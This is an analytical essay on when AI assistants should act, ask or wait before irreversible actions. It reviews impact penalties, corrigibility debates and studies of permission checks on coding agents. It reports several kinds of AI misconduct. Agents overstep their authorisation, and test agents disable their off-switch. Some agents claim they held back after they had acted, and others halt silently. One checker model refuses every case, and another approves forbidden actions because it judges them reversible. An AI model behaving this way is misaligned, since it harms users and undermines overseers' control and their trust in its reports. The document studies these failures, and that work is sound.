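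Suppose the family has three files, each of which can be present or gone, so there are eight possible states. As long as all the files exist, the assistant can reach any of the eight. If it permanently deletes one file, it can no longer reach the four states that include that file, and the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. Deleting a second raises the penalty to 0.75. Moving a file to the bin closes off nothing and costs nothing in the simplest version. (Another version also adds a small penalty for possibilities that take longer to reach.)

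The simplest version penalizes deleting a file by 0.5 whether the file is an advertisement or the only scan of a recipe card, because it counts every state equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value and learning those weights from human feedback. That would bring back the original problem, because an assistant that assigns no value to handwriting would learn the wrong weights.

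Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a related method called attainable utility preservation. Besides its real task, the agent has a set of auxiliary goals. Q_i(a) is the total reward it could still earn on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these amounts, compared with doing nothing:

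penalty = sum over i of |Q_i(a) − Q_i(nothing)|

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ sum over i of Q_i(nothing)

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and the agent could earn 10, 6 and 4 on them if it did nothing now. After an action, it could earn 10, 2 and 5. The changes are 0, 4 and 1, so the penalty is 5, or 0.25 after dividing by the do-nothing total of 20. If λ is 0.67 and the task is worth 1, the adjusted reward is about 0.83.

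The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people want. In tests by Turner and colleagues, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent avoid damage. They attribute this to different goals depending on many of the same things. Broken factory equipment, for example, makes almost any product harder to make, including whichever one the owner turns out to want. If the agent protects its ability to pursue many goals, it will often protect its ability to pursue the right one after a correction.

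### How the penalties go wrong

Both teams tested their methods in tiny simulated worlds made of squares, each designed to expose one kind of bad behaviour.

| Agent's task | Behaviour to avoid | A design that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal behind a box | Pushing the box into a corner, where it stays | No penalty |
| Reach a goal past a pacing person | Bumping into the person | No penalty |
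| Reach a goal before being switched off | Disabling the off-switch | A penalty only for lost abilities |
| Reach a goal near a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a diner | Taking the sushi off the belt | Comparison with the starting state |
| Save a vase from falling off a belt | Putting the vase back after collecting the reward | Comparison with a world where the agent never acted |

Turner and colleagues used a moving pallet instead of the sushi, and the full version of their method behaved well in all five of their worlds. In the off-switch world, that meant leaving the switch alone and not finishing the task.

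The sushi test shows how a cautious agent can block other people's changes. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent designed to preserve the starting state takes the food away before the diner can eat it. A family assistant with the same design might stop the daughter from throwing out her old essays.

Comparing the present with a world where the agent never acted removes this problem but creates another. In that world the vase falls and breaks, so an agent that saves it keeps receiving a penalty for the difference, which it can end by putting the vase back on the belt. Similarly, the family's assistant might save the daughter's coursework on the last day before the school's system erases it, get credit for doing so, and then delete it.

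The solution in both papers is to compare each action with doing nothing at that one step, so that the agent is penalized for each change only once. But this works only if doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where the car will crash if the agent stops steering. The crash would spill the coffee in the car, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it while driving normally.

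Turner and colleagues also penalise gains in ability, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes more able to pursue almost any goal. Krakovna and colleagues warn that this can hinder useful changes. For example, the penalty would apply to an assistant that repaired the family's printer, because the repair would make new things possible.

The simplest failure is an agent that does nothing. In Turner and colleagues' worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and with it every chance to pursue the auxiliary goals, so the penalty is at its maximum on their scale. Finishing a task worth 1 then earns only 1 − λ, where λ is the weight on the penalty. With λ at 0.67, the agent gains 0.33 and finishes, but at 1.2 it would lose 0.2, so it never reaches the goal. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful.

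*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) automates this adjustment while the agent is running and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. Because the limit applies to an average, it does not rule out a single permanent disaster.

These experiments show which incentives each design creates, but they don't show how to build a cautious assistant for a real home. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β for each test and kept the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences, which no developer of a real assistant could look up. Their exact measure also requires the route between every pair of states. Thirty files, each either present or gone, give about a billion states and a billion billion pairs.

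### When doing nothing is irreversible

If the assistant doesn't send the daughter's college application by midnight, she may have to wait a year. If it doesn't renew the father's prescription before a holiday weekend, he may fall ill before the medicine arrives. Critics therefore argue that a preference for reversible actions protects people from losses the assistant causes by acting while exposing them to losses it causes by waiting. The OECD makes a similar point in economics, noting that a project's benefits and costs can both be irreversible.

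An assistant that waits for approval can be expensive even when each wait is short. Suppose a small shop's assistant holds 50 large orders a week for the owner to approve, and one customer in ten gives up and buys elsewhere. If each order brings $40 in profit, the shop loses $200 a week. If one order in 200 is fraudulent and costs $300, checking them all saves at most $75 a week.

Losses from waiting are also harder to notice. The family can see that its recipe scans are gone, but not that the assistant let a refund offer expire. A developer who relied on complaints would hear more about rash actions than missed chances, and might make the assistant more timid than the family would like.

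Defenders of caution have good replies. Waiting keeps both options open until a deadline passes, while a permanent action closes one immediately. If the assistant tells the mother what it hasn't done, she can still do it herself. And inaction often loses only the value of the task, while an action can do far more damage, as when an assistant asked to tidy a few folders destroys an archive. But that last reply doesn't work for the prescription, because leaving the father without medicine could do much more harm than ordering a box he doesn't need.

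Delay can be added to the worked example. Suppose there is a chance h that the mother answers too late and the action is no longer worth anything. Asking then yields

0.8 × 100 × (1 − h) − 10 = 70 − 80h

Acting at once yields 20 if a mistake is permanent, so the assistant should still ask unless the chance of a late answer is above 62.5%. If a late answer also led to illness or a lost year at college, the threshold would be much lower.

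Inaction can be harder to reverse than action, so an assistant that prefers reversible options will sometimes act before it has approval. Suppose the hospital offers the father an earlier appointment and gives him an hour to accept. If the assistant accepts, he can cancel the next day, but if it waits for his approval, someone else may take the appointment. Accepting and telling him at once keeps his choices open. An assistant would get this case right if it compared what each option leaves possible, rather than treating inaction as the safe default.

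### What developers instruct their assistants to do

The companies' written rules are meant to allow for both kinds of loss. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It says that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time. Claude should look for ways to avoid this delay, such as finding a way to ask someone a question or making its choices clear and reversible, and should keep working in the meantime. It should take special care before potentially destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the time.

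OpenAI (2025) gives similar instructions in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. One risk it lists is that an assistant misreads a request and deletes a user's files. The assistant should work out which actions depend heavily on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask about those where appropriate. It should also make its actions easy to reverse where possible, for example by backing up a file it changes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent is expected to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world.

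Both companies leave the model to weigh the downsides. Neither forbids irreversible actions or requires the model to ask before each one, so we can't tell from the rules alone whether an assistant is too timid.

### How often an automatic check gets it wrong

Better evidence comes from automatic checks that approve or block an agent's actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes one that works in two stages. A quick filter checks each action that could do real damage and is instructed to err toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, a slower stage reasons about it and makes the final decision.

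Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 actions from its employees' real work and on 52 "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick filter alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower stage thus prevents about 810 needless blocks per 10,000 actions, but lets through five or six more of the 52 overeager actions. A needless block is usually a minor setback, because the agent learns why the check stopped it and tries another way. If the check blocks it three times in a row or 20 times in total, the system brings in a person. At a rate of 0.4%, an assistant that took 200 ordinary actions a day would be needlessly blocked less than once a day.

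The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. With only 52 cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also omits harm that nobody noticed, because Anthropic found the cases when an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite a project's shared history.

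*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same system on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each made the user's aim clear but left open which items the agent could touch or how much risk it could take. The system missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside the current project without the system's check, and more than a third of the actions were such edits. Among the 160 actions it did check, the system still missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of those that didn't.

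Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 17% and 81% to the different kinds of work. Most everyday coding requests specify more than theirs did. But a request to "tidy the family's files" resembles theirs, because it doesn't specify whose files or what counts as clutter.

### Timid and reckless at once

If a check blocks a third of permitted actions and approves most forbidden ones, making it stricter or more lenient will only exchange one error for the other. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by running three coding agents on the same 128 tasks. The agents' own checks approved between 54% and 93% of forbidden actions and blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted ones. None of the three was statistically significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one.

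The checks often lacked the information they needed to judge an action correctly. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had seen. For example, a user might ask the agent to remove old test files without saying that colleagues' files should stay. Yang and colleagues then replayed the recorded actions with one sentence added to each request, stating whose items the agent could change and in which part of the system.

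| Agent | Forbidden actions approved, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code** | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| **Codex** | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| **Qwen Code** | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The added sentence made the checks both safer and less timid. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with it, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs, and the share of tasks that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25% to 94%. Yang and colleagues wrote the sentences from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. A family's instructions won't always be, and nobody tested how well the checks work when the sentence leaves something out.

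Using a stronger model for the check was a poor substitute for this information. With Claude Opus 5.5 as Claude Code's checker, misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24 actions. But the model refused to answer every time the system passed it a case for careful reasoning, and the system treats a refusal as a block, so the drop in misses doesn't show better judgement. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, needless blocks rose from 23 to 134.

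A preference for reversible actions can also make an assistant less obedient. In one run with the added sentence, Codex's checker rated 76 of 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorised. Of these, it blocked all 46 it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk. In its reasons for 15 of those 16 approvals, it described the action as reversible, limited or small. Reversibility is a good reason not to interrupt someone about a doubtful case, but it doesn't justify doing something the person has ruled out.

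### Agents that stop too late

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, measured both errors in the agents themselves. They built 263 pairs of tasks, identical except for one detail. In one version the agent should go ahead, and in the other the changed detail, such as a missing fact or two conflicting records, means it should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

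The 17 models tested did the right thing in 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted, but in only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both the acting and stopping versions right in 59.5% of task pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than a point lower and was the only model better at stopping (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Developers have since released stronger models, so the exact scores are dated.

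On average, these agents were not too timid. They were no more careful when their actions would change something, refusing or asking in 63% of tasks that involved changes and 62% of those that only required a report.

Many failures came from bad timing. In a task that required cancelling and rebooking a flight, seven models cancelled it before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the cases where they should have stopped, agents acted and then told the user that they had held back. In another 17.8%, they took no harmful action but never told the user that they had stopped or why. A family would experience such a silent halt as timidity, and nobody would know that there was still something to do.

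Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that developers encourage agents to press on. Human raters tend to prefer confident, finished answers. Many tests give no credit for a justified pause, and some give zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a credit card number. They propose that an agent pause only the next step and state what is missing. If someone asks it to "give Sarah a bonus", it should ask which Sarah, how much and why. If it can't tell whether a payment went through, it should check once and then hand the matter to a person.

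In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, software that enforced such pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions but made 8% to 25% of authorised tasks unusable. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian found that developers can adjust this balance, so the software can be more cautious about bank transfers than about calendar entries.

### When caution is cheap

How much timidity reduces an assistant's usefulness depends mainly on how many of its actions are irreversible. Suppose a permanent mistake costs 300 and a question costs 10, as in the worked example, but only 1% of the irreversible actions are unwanted. By the rule, the assistant shouldn't ask about any of them, because asking is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above 10/300, or 3.3%. The table shows what happens if an assistant that takes 200 actions a day asks about every irreversible one anyway and always gets the right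 answer.

| Share of actions that are irreversible | Questions per day | Cost of asking | Losses prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8%, as in Anthropic's sample | 1.6 | 16 | 4.8 | −11.2 |
| 20%, as for an assistant that mostly writes letters | 40 | 400 | 120 | −280 |

The loss from needless caution is 0.8%, about the same as from one extra question a day, and the other 198 actions go ahead without delay. The assistant itself estimated that 1% of the irreversible actions are unwanted, and it will tend to estimate too low if it misunderstands the family. If 10% are really unwanted, asking about all of them prevents losses of 48 a day, while the loss from asking stays at 16. When irreversible actions are rare, always asking about them takes little from the family and protects them even when the assistant is wrongly confident.

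At 20%, the assistant would be too timid to be useful, because answering forty questions a day would take the mother more time than the assistant saved her. It should instead handle most letters under general rules she has agreed to and ask only about the few that the rules don't cover.

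## How much must an assistant know about its principal's values before it acts?

An assistant that handles most letters under general rules needs some idea of what the family cares about to notice a letter the rules don't cover. People who favour correctable assistants think a rough idea is enough to start with. Their critics reply that before an irreversible action, the assistant already needs to know much of what correction would have taught it later.

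### The case for starting with a rough idea

Alignment researchers call an AI system corrigible if it accepts correction and helps people to correct it. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano argues that such a system can start with an imperfect picture of its principal's values, because the most important preferences are easy to predict. An assistant doesn't have to know its principal well to predict that she wants it to stop when told to, or that she doesn't want it to lie to her. If a plan appeals to the assistant only because it would mislead her, the assistant can predict that she would object.

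An assistant that knows its principal's preferences only approximately can still work out that she would like it to know them better. It therefore helps her improve its understanding, and if it helps to build a successor, it tries to give the successor her preferences instead of its own distorted copy. Christiano contrasts a balance beam, which a walker can fall off at any moment, with the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes keep the walker on course. He calls the ravine a "broad basin of attraction", though he accepts that some mistakes clearly lead to disaster.

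In *0. CAST*, Max Harms (2024) proposes making corrigibility a system's only goal. A system with almost any other goal has a reason to resist being changed, because it would then achieve less of that goal. Potham and Harms (2025) describe the aim as building a system that wants to remain under human control "rather than pre-loading complex values". Harms expects caution and low impact to follow from this goal. Such an assistant might keep the recipe scans even if it saw no value in handwriting, because deleting them would take a decision away from the family.

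Harms has since warned that the proposal's mathematical measure of corrigibility "failed catastrophically", that the picture of a basin has a serious flaw, and that it is unclear whether nearly corrigible systems would become more or less corrigible over time. Harms also told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that essentially nobody had tested the idea in experiments. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) offers a way to modify nearly any goal so that the system accepts updates and performs no worse, but someone still has to notice a mistake before they can send an update.

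Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, has argued since 2024 for systems whose main goal is to follow instructions, including a standing instruction to "do what I mean and check". In a discussion under Herd's *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), a reader objected that an assistant can only do what its principal means if it understands her values, so following instructions perfectly might amount to sharing those values. Herd agreed that perfection would require perfect understanding, but said his approach tolerates far more error because the principal can explain what she means and the assistant can ask. For example, she could tell it to "check carefully about what I meant before doing anything I might hate".

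An assistant can follow that instruction only if it knows what she might hate, and the one that deleted the recipe scans did not.

### What the assistant has to know already

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), the computer engineer Wei Dai described what he does when he tries to be corrigible. He builds a picture of the other person from everything he knows about them and about people in general. He uses this picture to work out what they mean, then looks for an action that fulfils the request, respects their values and keeps them in control. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words. Dai argued that an assistant without it would take requests too literally and misread them without noticing.

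Dai was responding to a particular training plan of Christiano's, which split tasks into pieces small enough that none could mislead or manipulate the person supervising it. He argued that a system that learns from people in small pieces misses what they understand only when they consider a task as a whole, while one that learns in large pieces may corrupt the people it is learning from. He therefore saw no clear way for a system to learn corrigibility safely.

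In the discussion that followed, Dai imagined asking an AI system to make him money. The system hacks into his bank without leaving a trace because it doesn't know he would consider this wrong. Christiano replied that the system could still be corrigible, provided it hadn't hidden the hack to avoid being corrected. He attributed the mistake to a lack of competence and expected a competent system to avoid it. He also thought it was nowhere near severe enough to take the system out of the basin.

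Dai later noted that he had been using "corrigibility" more broadly than Christiano, to include the ability to understand the user. His objection doesn't depend on that definition. He argued that a system much worse than a typical person at understanding its user would have to refuse most requests or make many more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano doubted that such a system would necessarily be more dangerous overall, since understanding the user is only one of many things that affect safety.

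They were partly judging mistakes by different standards. Christiano asked whether people could still correct the system afterwards. By that standard, the letter to the aunt is a recoverable mistake, because the family can still tell the assistant never to mention anyone's health again. But an assistant can destroy the family's only photographs and still be completely under their control. Christiano's argument therefore gives reason to think that misunderstandings need not end with people losing control of AI, but it gives much less reassurance about what a particular family may lose in the meantime.

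Another participant described how a system of the kind Christiano proposed might learn about a vase. It searches its records for anything about the vase, finds nothing and carries on. The system records that vases are breakable and starts to take more care only after the vase breaks and someone complains.

### Why nobody can supply all the values first

Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that an assistant working in the open world cannot be taught everything it needs to know beforehand. Suppose a robot learns to make coffee in kitchens where the counter holds only mugs and ingredients, then finds a vase on the counter. Breaking the vase could be bad, harmless or even desirable, and all three possibilities fit its training data. A more intelligent robot couldn't tell which is right either, because the answer isn't in the data.

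The robot's developers could add vases to its training, but the next kitchen may contain something else they didn't think of, possibly something that didn't exist during training. Plaut concludes that nobody can design or learn in advance a reward function that is right in every situation. Constant supervision wouldn't solve this either, because there will be too many systems to watch, and people often react too slowly to check each action.

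Plaut wants agents to recognise unfamiliar or uncertain situations, ask for help, and do nothing risky while they wait. When a situation requires a risk, the agent should let a supervisor decide whether to take it. He is more concerned with "irreparable" errors than irreversible ones, because people can adequately repair some things they can't reverse.

His argument counts against waiting until an assistant knows all its principal's values, since it never will. It also shows why an assistant needs some knowledge of those values before it starts, because a robot that treats the vase as just another object on the counter has no reason to stop and ask.

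### Knowing that something might matter

A third view, between these two, is that an assistant needs only enough knowledge to recognise when it should ask. A participant in the 2018 discussion, writing as zhukeepa, called an assistant "high-impact calibrated" if, whenever its principal would consider an action high-impact, the assistant recognises it as high-impact with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If the family's assistant faces 50 such actions a year, it misses on average at most one every two years when ε is 0.01, and at most five a year when ε is 0.1.

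Zhukeepa thought that an assistant could reach a low ε only by seeing the world much as its principal does. His example was an awkward friend who takes slips of paper on dates and reads out clever replies from them. It is easy to tell the friend to leave the slips at home, but much harder to explain what is wrong with them in a way that prevents similar mistakes. A programmer can tolerate such mistakes in an assistant because restoring an earlier version of the code usually fixes even the worst of them. A founder who hands over a company to the wrong chief executive may be unable to undo the damage.

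Christiano replied that an assistant could recognise most of the important cases from "simple arguments about irreversibility and resource consumption". It takes little wisdom to see that signing a permanently binding agreement is a big decision, though deciding whether to sign may take a great deal. Similarly, the assistant could notice that the recipe scans are the only images of something a relative wrote by hand, without knowing what they are worth to anyone.

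A rough estimate is enough here because a needless question does far less harm than a permanent loss. If a question takes 50 cents' worth of the mother's attention and the assistant sees a 1% chance that she cares about the scans, it should ask, regardless of whether it values the loss at $500 or $5,000. If it has overestimated the loss, the family wastes 50 cents' worth of attention. An assistant that has to decide alone could cost them thousands of dollars by underestimating the loss.

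The assistant still has to see that there is a chance, and it will most often fail to do so in the parts of the family's affairs it misunderstands most, which is where the family most needs it to ask. Rough knowledge therefore reduces the circularity that Armstrong described but doesn't remove it.

Experiments by Plaut and his colleagues show how an agent can fail to notice that it needs help. In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent skilfully jumped over it and went on to the right-hand wall. Going to the wall had always led to the coin during training, so the agent couldn't learn from its training which of the two it was meant to reach.

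The researchers then let the agent hand over to a mentor when it seemed to need help. The more sophisticated methods of detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking in randomly chosen levels. One of the two best methods gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at every step, so it usually asked in levels it was taking a long time to finish. Plaut points out that this worked only because going to the wall did no harm. If the wall had been dangerous, the agent might have reached it before asking.

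Language models did better in another of the group's experiments, perhaps because their training data contains so much about what people value. The researchers gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks and told them they could quit. In the more detailed version of this instruction, they told the models to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. It didn't describe any particular user's values. On average, the detailed instruction raised the models' safety scores by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness scores by only 0.03. Another language model assigned the scores, and Plaut notes that the reminder to be careful may have helped more than the option to quit.

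### Short lists of forbidden actions

A fixed prohibition can protect people even when the assistant's estimate is wrong. Suppose the family forbids the assistant from deleting any file without asking unless an identical copy exists elsewhere. The typed recipes are not identical to the scans, so the rule protects the scans even if the assistant is certain they are worthless. If the rule said only "a copy", the assistant would have to decide whether the typed version counted as one, and it would make its original mistake again.

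Such rules work best for grave harms that nearly everyone wants to avoid. People disagree about exactly how much risk is acceptable, but an assistant can stay well below the disputed levels. Another participant in the discussion with Dai suggested treating grave moral errors this way, leaving "a wide berth" around anything that resembles one. The assistant then doesn't have to settle the borderline cases, though it also gives up some actions that would have been fine.

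Lists of prohibitions work less well as they get longer. A reader of Herd's essay warned that developers who rely on prohibitions will need a huge list, with caveats and criteria for doubtful cases, as AI systems become more capable. The reader proposed that the system instead think through the consequences for other people and weigh them, which requires a good understanding of human values.

Plaut's argument about reward functions applies to prohibitions too. "Never change the dose of a medicine" is a good rule until the doctor changes the dose. Allowing changes that the right person confirms would avoid this problem. But if the assistant needed confirmation before telling anyone anything about the family, it would have to ask before writing almost any letter.

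### The three positions compared

The table applies the three positions to each kind of harm. The last column shows whether the principal could fill the gap between rough and detailed knowledge by answering a question.

| Harm | If the family relies on correction, it can | To decide alone, the assistant must know | To realise it should ask, it must know | Could a question supply the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
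| **Death** | Protect other people | How much risk this person accepts, and for what | That the action could kill someone | Usually, if there is time |
| **Destroyed assets** | Restore what survives elsewhere | What each item means to each member of the family | That no identical copy exists | Yes |
| **Leaks** | Prevent further leaks | Who may know each fact | That someone may want the fact kept private | Yes, if it asks the person concerned |
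| **Lost trust** | Win some of it back slowly | How each person would react | That others will hold the principal responsible | Partly, because the principal may misjudge them |
| **Changed preferences** | Do little if she no longer objects | Which changes she would accept, and by whose standards | That she may value doing the task herself | Partly, and best before the change |

Death is the hardest of these harms to repair, but recognising the danger takes the least detailed knowledge. To avoid silencing the father's medicine reminder, the assistant only had to know that missing a dose could kill him. It didn't have to know in advance how he weighed his sleep against his health, because he could have told it.

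To avoid leaks, the assistant needs much finer knowledge, because the same fact may be harmless to one reader and painful to another. If it knows 200 facts about the family and writes to 100 people, that makes 20,000 combinations of fact and reader, too many for anyone to go through. A rough category such as "health" covers many of them, and one question to the father could settle most of what his relatives are allowed to know. The category fails when harmless facts together reveal private information, as in the posts on the patients' forum.

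Questions work less well for trust, because the father can say what he wants his sister to know but not how she will feel about a letter from a machine. They are least reliable for changed preferences. In the comments on Herd's essay, one reader imagined an assistant that is told to fetch coffee and instead rearranges its principal's life so that he sleeps better and stops wanting coffee. Another described a man who keeps trying and failing to quit smoking. He may really want to quit and be smoking by mistake, or really want to smoke and be trying to quit for appearances. His answer may depend on whether the assistant asks before or after a cigarette.

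### When the assistant is far more capable than its principal

Christiano expects better systems to predict their supervisors' objections more accurately. But Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) argues that, outside a few simple cases, a strongly corrigible system has to work out what people value, and that this matters more as its decisions become more powerful and longer-lasting. In the comments on the post, Christiano agreed that if there is a useful concept of corrigibility, nobody had yet defined it precisely.

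Greater ability can also magnify small errors about values. A commenter on *Corrigibility* explained that a system searching through many plans tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. Suppose every plan is equally good and the system's estimates have independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best-looking of ten plans will seem about 15 points better than it is, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 32 points better. The commenter's remedy was to judge unfamiliar outcomes by a pessimistic estimate, since people may have had a good reason for never bringing about something they easily could have.

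Asking the principal also becomes less dependable. Zhukeepa pointed out that people are often wrong about which actions will have a large impact. An assistant that asks about exactly the actions its principal would consider important will therefore miss the same dangers as the principal. This matters most for effects nobody has seen before, because neither the assistant nor the principal has experience to learn from.

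Even when the assistant and its principal both see that a decision is momentous, the principal may be unable to say what to do. Christiano gave the example of a permanently binding agreement, and thought it might take extraordinary sophistication to tell which agreements were good. He hoped a corrigible system could discuss the risk with people and act reasonably given the limits of its abilities, though he did not claim it would get these decisions right. Dai doubted that a system that had improvised its understanding of human values would know its limits. Christiano agreed that a system may find it hard to recognise its own errors, but saw no reason to expect it to be consistently overconfident.

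Christiano also thought that if such a system devised a plan that worked by killing someone, it would have to recognise this, and recognise that it was bad or at least risky enough to check with a person. That is coarse knowledge, and he thought researchers could probably test for some of it. He conceded that the system would lack it in some situations, for example if a plan looked good on paper and nothing showed that it would kill anyone.

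Asking for approval before each action may not prevent a bad result either. Another commenter on *Corrigibility* imagined a series of actions that people would approve one by one, because they prefer each action once the previous one has happened, but that ends in a world they would have rejected at the start.

Harms adds that a corrigible system is extremely vulnerable to misuse because it will help whoever controls it, and insists that the most powerful ones must answer only to wise people. Herd also warns that instructions may be foolish, malicious or accidentally catastrophic. He suggests that a system predict the likely results of a major request before carrying it out. This check improves as the system gets better at prediction. The principal could then judge a description of the outcome, which may be easier than judging the plan, but she would have to rely on the system's forecast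 of something nobody had ever seen.
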